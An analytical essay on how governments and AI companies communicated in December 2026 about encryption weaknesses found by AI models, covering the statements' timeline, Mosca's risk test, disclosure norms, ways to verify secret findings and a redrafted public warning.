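In July anyone could see that someone had broken into Hugging Face, and outsiders eventually read some of OpenAI's records. In December the public had no comparable evidence. Governments and companies warned of a newly found weakness in some of the encryption in daily use, but they didn't say which encryption was affected or show how they knew.

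### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. People depend on it for bank logins, passwords, calls, chats and home Wi-Fi, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). Digital signatures, which rely on related mathematics, let a phone check that a software update comes from its manufacturer.

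A browser and a bank's server start without a shared secret key, so they have to agree on one over a connection that others may be monitoring. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main older methods, multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result is very hard. The other method, elliptic-curve cryptography, uses a different mathematical problem and shorter keys.

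A large enough quantum computer could solve both puzzles. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published post-quantum standards that should withstand attacks from one. They run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics. The two best known, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot in such a lattice is extremely hard.

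The name "post-quantum" made the December warnings confusing, because AI models had found the new weaknesses without a quantum computer. Replacing the old encryption methods with post-quantum ones fixes these weaknesses and also protects against quantum computers. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name, in a post that Tsai (2026) collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

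### Nine statements in six days

The wording in the table comes mostly from the speakers' own texts. The British entries also draw on Otto, Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Subject | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its papers on the newer, lattice-based standards | No practical effect today, but "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run |
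| 2 December | NCSC (UK) | Anthropic's papers | No threat to post-quantum cryptography, so keep to existing timelines |
| 2 December | NSA (US) | Private findings about encryption now in use | With quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The private findings | They "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
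| 2 December | NCSC | The NSA's warning | "Urgent action" for organisations, "a measured approach" for most users |
| 2 December, late evening | Eight technology companies | The NSA's warning | Adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible" |
| 3 December | NIST | Anthropic's papers | It "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards |
| 3 December | The NCSC's chief technical officer | The private findings | The discovery is "new" and "valid", with no immediate threat |
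| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The private findings | They "aren't an immediate threat to the public" |

Anthropic handled the papers of 30 November well. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company sent its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, and to the US government before publishing them. It then released the work for anyone to check. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Within days, readers had the finding, a statement of its limits and an independent assessment. Some security experts still objected to the announcement, pointing out that RSA was unaffected and useful quantum computers were years away.

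The trouble began on Wednesday, when the second finding arrived. On Monday people had heard that an AI model had found a theoretical attack on the new encryption, and now the NSA was telling them to adopt the new encryption quickly. Nobody explained that these were separate matters. Matishak and Martin wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, while Otto presented the NSA's push as a response to that research. When NIST (2026) spoke on Thursday, it reassured people only about the research that Anthropic had published.

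Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in one sentence on Saturday that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The agencies could have published that sentence on Wednesday at no extra risk, because the NSA had advised adopting the lattice-based standards, and anyone could infer from this that it still trusted them.

### A significant threat that was not immediate

Most of the confusion concerned two American statements of 2 December. The NSA (2026) wrote of a "significant threat", and Reuters led with that phrase in a report that The Korea Herald reprinted as *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, the NSA signed a joint statement that found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have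 Always* (2026).

They can both be true. The NSA was addressing people who run classified and military networks, and it warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer in Canada, devised a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years a secret has to last, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. If *x* + *y* > *z*, the owner is already too late to protect every message for as long as it needs to stay secret.

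Suppose that replacement takes four years and that a practical attack is ten years away. A bank's login code is worthless after a few minutes, so *x* is close to zero and the total is about four years, less than the ten until an attack. A military plan that must stay secret for 25 years gives a total of 29, far more than ten. Someone who records that plan today could read it 15 years too early. The threat is therefore significant for the military plan but remote for the login code, although both rely on the same mathematics. These figures are invented, because no agency has published an estimate of *z*.

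The reassurance was also hard to interpret. Saying there was no "immediate and widespread" threat did not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets, or one that would affect everybody in 2029. The NCSC and the two companies later said simply that there was no immediate threat. Careful readers could wonder whether "widespread" was a hint or just an official's drafting habit.

Deadlines varied too. The NSA wanted its audience to move "immediately", while the British target for the highest-priority work was still 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026). Otto wrote that a presidential order in June had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin wrote that agencies still had until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for their most important systems. An unrelated rule requires new national security purchases to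 use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, so an outsider could not tell how much of the urgency was new.

### What people could do, and who was asking

The agencies did some things well by the standards of crisis communication. All the speakers agreed on the main action, moving to post-quantum encryption, which matters more than whether they used the same adjectives. The NSA gave its specialist audience a usable list that began with finding out where they use encryption. The three agencies called their finding a "current assessment", which signals that it may change. In Britain, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, distinguished organisations with sensitive data from most users, and asked most users only to improve their general security and take a measured approach to the change.

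Ordinary Americans heard much less about what to do. The NSA told them that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography, but its instructions were for the operators of national security systems. On 5 December a US official told Axios that bank accounts were safe and that people "don't need to hoard food". By then even cybersecurity experts had struggled to work out how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Xcelcor, a small security website, gave clearer advice in *Anthropic and OpenAI found encryption weaknesses* (2026). It told readers not to change their passwords, and to keep their browsers and phones up to date because current versions already use newer encryption.

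Too much alarm can also do harm in this case. Soghoian worries about a rushed upgrade like the Y2K computer fix, but without its years of planning and testing. A hospital that replaces its encryption badly can lose access to its own systems even without an attack. NIST's phrase "both urgency and care" was probably the best short description of what organisations should aim for.

The phrase "no evidence" did harm again. On 3 December experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). They may well have been right that nobody had cracked it. But the evidence was secret, so experts who had not seen it could only have meant that they had not been shown any. On the same day a British official who had been told about the discovery called it valid.

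Every speaker also had interests. The NSA protects American secrets and reads other countries' secrets, so it may benefit when a weakness stays unfixed abroad. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that it had planted a back door in a standard random number generator, which NIST later withdrew. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community sees the agency as a malicious actor, yet considers it the most useful source of technical information in this episode.

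Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had consulted the government on what to publish and when, which few companies would volunteer. They also used part of a short warning to defend their practice of testing models for code-breaking ability, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. The argument may be sound, but the companies have an interest in making it. In their favour, both are spending money to move their own systems years earlier than planned.

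Several of the eight companies that backed the NSA sell cloud services, which organisations may buy when they replace old systems. Otto also quotes a security officer at Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption keys, calling the alert a reason to start now. These commercial interests don't make the advice wrong, but a reader could fairly give more weight to NIST, which has nothing to sell.

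The joint agency statement opened with American leadership and the Trump administration's commitment to it, and did not reassure readers until the eleventh sentence. The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden gives officials reason to fear that a warning with a political preamble will lose some of the people it needs to reach, though nobody has tested that on a security notice.

The NSA and the two companies did not say when they would speak next. NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, but gave no date. In the meantime, people offered their own assessments. Prince wrote that the matter was "a big deal", and *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) took its headline from the same post. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, replied in effect that people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the matter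 a strategic priority and not an emergency.

### What the markets showed

Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies "plunged" in the days before 5 December while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, but they give no figures. The Rupture Brief gives figures only for 5 December, when bitcoin rose roughly 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

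The warnings could plausibly have caused the fall, because bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures and the companies did not say whether that mathematics was affected. But rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption, were already spreading before the agencies spoke. Falling prices also force people who bought with borrowed money to sell, which can push prices down further. A 3% move in a day is ordinary for bitcoin. With nine statements in six days and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the week's movement was due to the warnings, or to any one of them.

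### Coordinated disclosure and open data

Security researchers have a standard way to handle a dangerous finding, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw first tells whoever can fix it, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details, because without one the maker could delay the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. After the maker releases a fix, the finder publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from it.

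Open data, the norm that pandemic scientists worked towards, has no such waiting period, because a virus can't exploit a published paper. Biologists once faced a problem closer to the one in December 2026. After reading two full papers on experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, a US advisory board asked journals in December 2011 to leave out key details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in full that year.

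Both customs end in publication, and they differ mainly in how long outsiders wait. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first half of coordinated disclosure by telling the government before the public. The second half, fixing the flaw before publishing it, is harder here. A software maker can send out a fix in weeks, but this flaw is in the mathematics, and nearly every organisation with a computer has to make repairs, so telling all of them would amount to telling the public.

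So the companies and officials had to choose whom to tell, and they seem to have left out people who could have helped. Filippo Valsorda maintains the cryptographic library of Go, a widely used programming language. Soghoian reports that Valsorda had to infer the problem from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. He concluded that the hidden discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

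The case for withholding the method is strong. Anyone with a working method could use it to read messages recorded years ago, so publishing it could do damage even after everyone has moved to new encryption. It may not be safe to publish a method that exposes stored secrets for a long time, but an attack on an old kind of signature is harmless once no device accepts that kind.

The case for withholding the name of the affected algorithm is weaker. The NSA had told operators to remove several methods without saying that any of them had been weakened. Besides Valsorda's inference, Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected, and the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". Schneier added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They call a method broken if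 an attack is faster than it should be, even when the attack would still take longer than anyone could wait.

By about 4 December, specialists had a good guess at the algorithm's name, and hostile specialists could read the same blogs. The IT manager of a small hospital probably had no idea, so secrecy about the name was hurting that manager more than it was hurting a foreign intelligence service. The counterargument is that official confirmation is worth much more than a guess, because it would tell every rival laboratory where to direct its computing power. That seems a good reason to wait days or weeks while critical systems move off the algorithm, but a poor reason to wait years. The companies gave no date or condition for saying more. They could have promised, for example, to name the algorithm once the main browsers and cloud services had stopped relying on it.

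### Who could check a secret finding and be believed

By 5 December several parties had vouched for the private findings, but they were not independent of one another. The two companies had made the discoveries, the NSA learned of them from the companies, and the NCSC learned of them from the NSA. Counting each party separately overstates the evidence, as it does with ten preprints that share one dataset. The best evidence was that two rivals had found weaknesses separately, but this rests on their own word, since they withheld the dates.

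Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, gave the most useful confirmation because he called the discovery "new" and "valid", a technical judgement that could be shown to be wrong. But he did not explain whether British mathematicians had repeated the work or only heard it described. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, so people who distrust one agency will probably distrust both. NIST would have been easier to believe, but it said almost nothing about the private findings.

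Academic cryptographers would probably have been the most credible messengers, but they were largely silent. Soghoian believes that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. Neither the NSA nor the two companies named an outside cryptographer who had checked the work. Yet Anthropic had used an outside group to review its lattice papers that same week, so a suitable body already existed.

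An episode from 2008 suggests how such a check can work. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. He told the main software makers in secret, they released fixes together on 8 July, and he asked that the details stay private for a month. Some experts doubted that the flaw was new. Kaminsky explained it privately to two of them, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, who then vouched for it in public and were persuasive because they had been sceptical. Thirteen days after the fixes came out, Ptacek's company published the details by accident.

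Each additional reviewer of a secret claim makes it more credible but also makes a leak more likely. Three or four reviewers are probably enough. They should have no tie to the companies or to an intelligence agency, and at least one should work outside the United States, since few people in Berlin or Delhi will trust an all-American panel. They must also be free to report that a claim is false or exaggerated. If reviewers may only confirm or keep quiet, outsiders cannot tell whether an expert who says nothing disagreed or was never asked, which makes any confirmation less convincing. Reviewers and companies could agree beforehand on what a verdict may cover, such as whether the claim is correct, whether an attack is possible with today's computers, and how quickly people should act.

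The reviewers' task depends on what the companies have. If the method already works in practice, the reviewers can create a key, keep the secret half and ask the company to find it. A correct answer proves the claim and reveals nothing about the method. If the method only speeds up an attack that is still impractical, they can run the same test with a smaller key. With the best public method, breaking a 160-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^80 steps, which would take a million of today's fastest chips years. A company that returned the answer within a week would clearly have a better method. Elliptic curves are only an example here, because nobody has officially named the affected mathematics. If the saving is too small to show up in any test, the reviewers have to read the proof.

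The companies can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their full write-up today. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered a comma. When the companies eventually release the paper, readers could use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the one they had in December. This would not show that the finding is true, but it would stop either company from improving its account without readers noticing. Nobody has tried these arrangements on an AI company's secret finding, so their value here is an inference.

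### The 2 December message, redrafted

The 147-word version below combines the NSA's warning and the joint statement into one notice from the agencies. It uses only facts that were public by 5 December.

> Anthropic and OpenAI have separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. British officials, whom we briefed, call the discovery valid. Independent cryptographers cannot yet check it, because we are withholding details that could help attackers. After consulting both companies, we see no immediate threat to the public, though that may change. You do not need to change your passwords, but we recommend keeping your phone and browser up to date. We advise operators of national security systems to start moving to post-quantum encryption now. Other organisations should speed up too, starting with their most sensitive systems, because adversaries are already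 storing encrypted data to read later. The first step is to list where you use encryption. The post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic's papers of 30 November, about those standards, are a separate matter. NIST will soon publish a faster timetable. Our next update will appear here on (date).

The main change is that one notice now covers both the size and timing of the danger. The redraft drops "significant threat" because the NSA used the phrase for the new findings and quantum computing together, and readers applied it to the findings alone. It also drops "widespread", which raised more questions than it answered. The sentence about stored data explains why specialists should hurry even though the public doesn't need to.

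It names the companies because readers can't judge a claim without knowing who made it. The agencies wrote of "American SI companies", but few people outside Washington would recognise "SI" as their abbreviation for "super intelligence". They may have wanted to protect the companies from spies or publicity, but the *Financial Times* identified both companies the next day.

Officials would most want to delete the third sentence. Admitting that nobody independent can check the finding will probably reduce trust in it a little, as labels for weak evidence did in the experiments on eye protection. The agencies should keep the sentence because it is true and because readers will notice the lack of independent confirmation anyway. Giving the reason along with the admission also makes people less likely to invent a worse one.

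The advice to the public is there because by 2 December nobody in the US government had said clearly what ordinary people should do. The last line leaves the date blank because only the agencies can set it, and none had done so.

The redraft has the advantage of three days' hindsight. The NCSC did not call the discovery valid until 3 December, so on the 2nd that sentence would have needed British agreement or would have had to be cut. The agencies probably knew everything else in it when they published. A drawback is that the NSA's six detailed instructions don't fit into 147 words and would have to go on a linked page. Before the next warning, the agencies could show both versions to a few hundred people and ask them how worried they are and what they think they should do.
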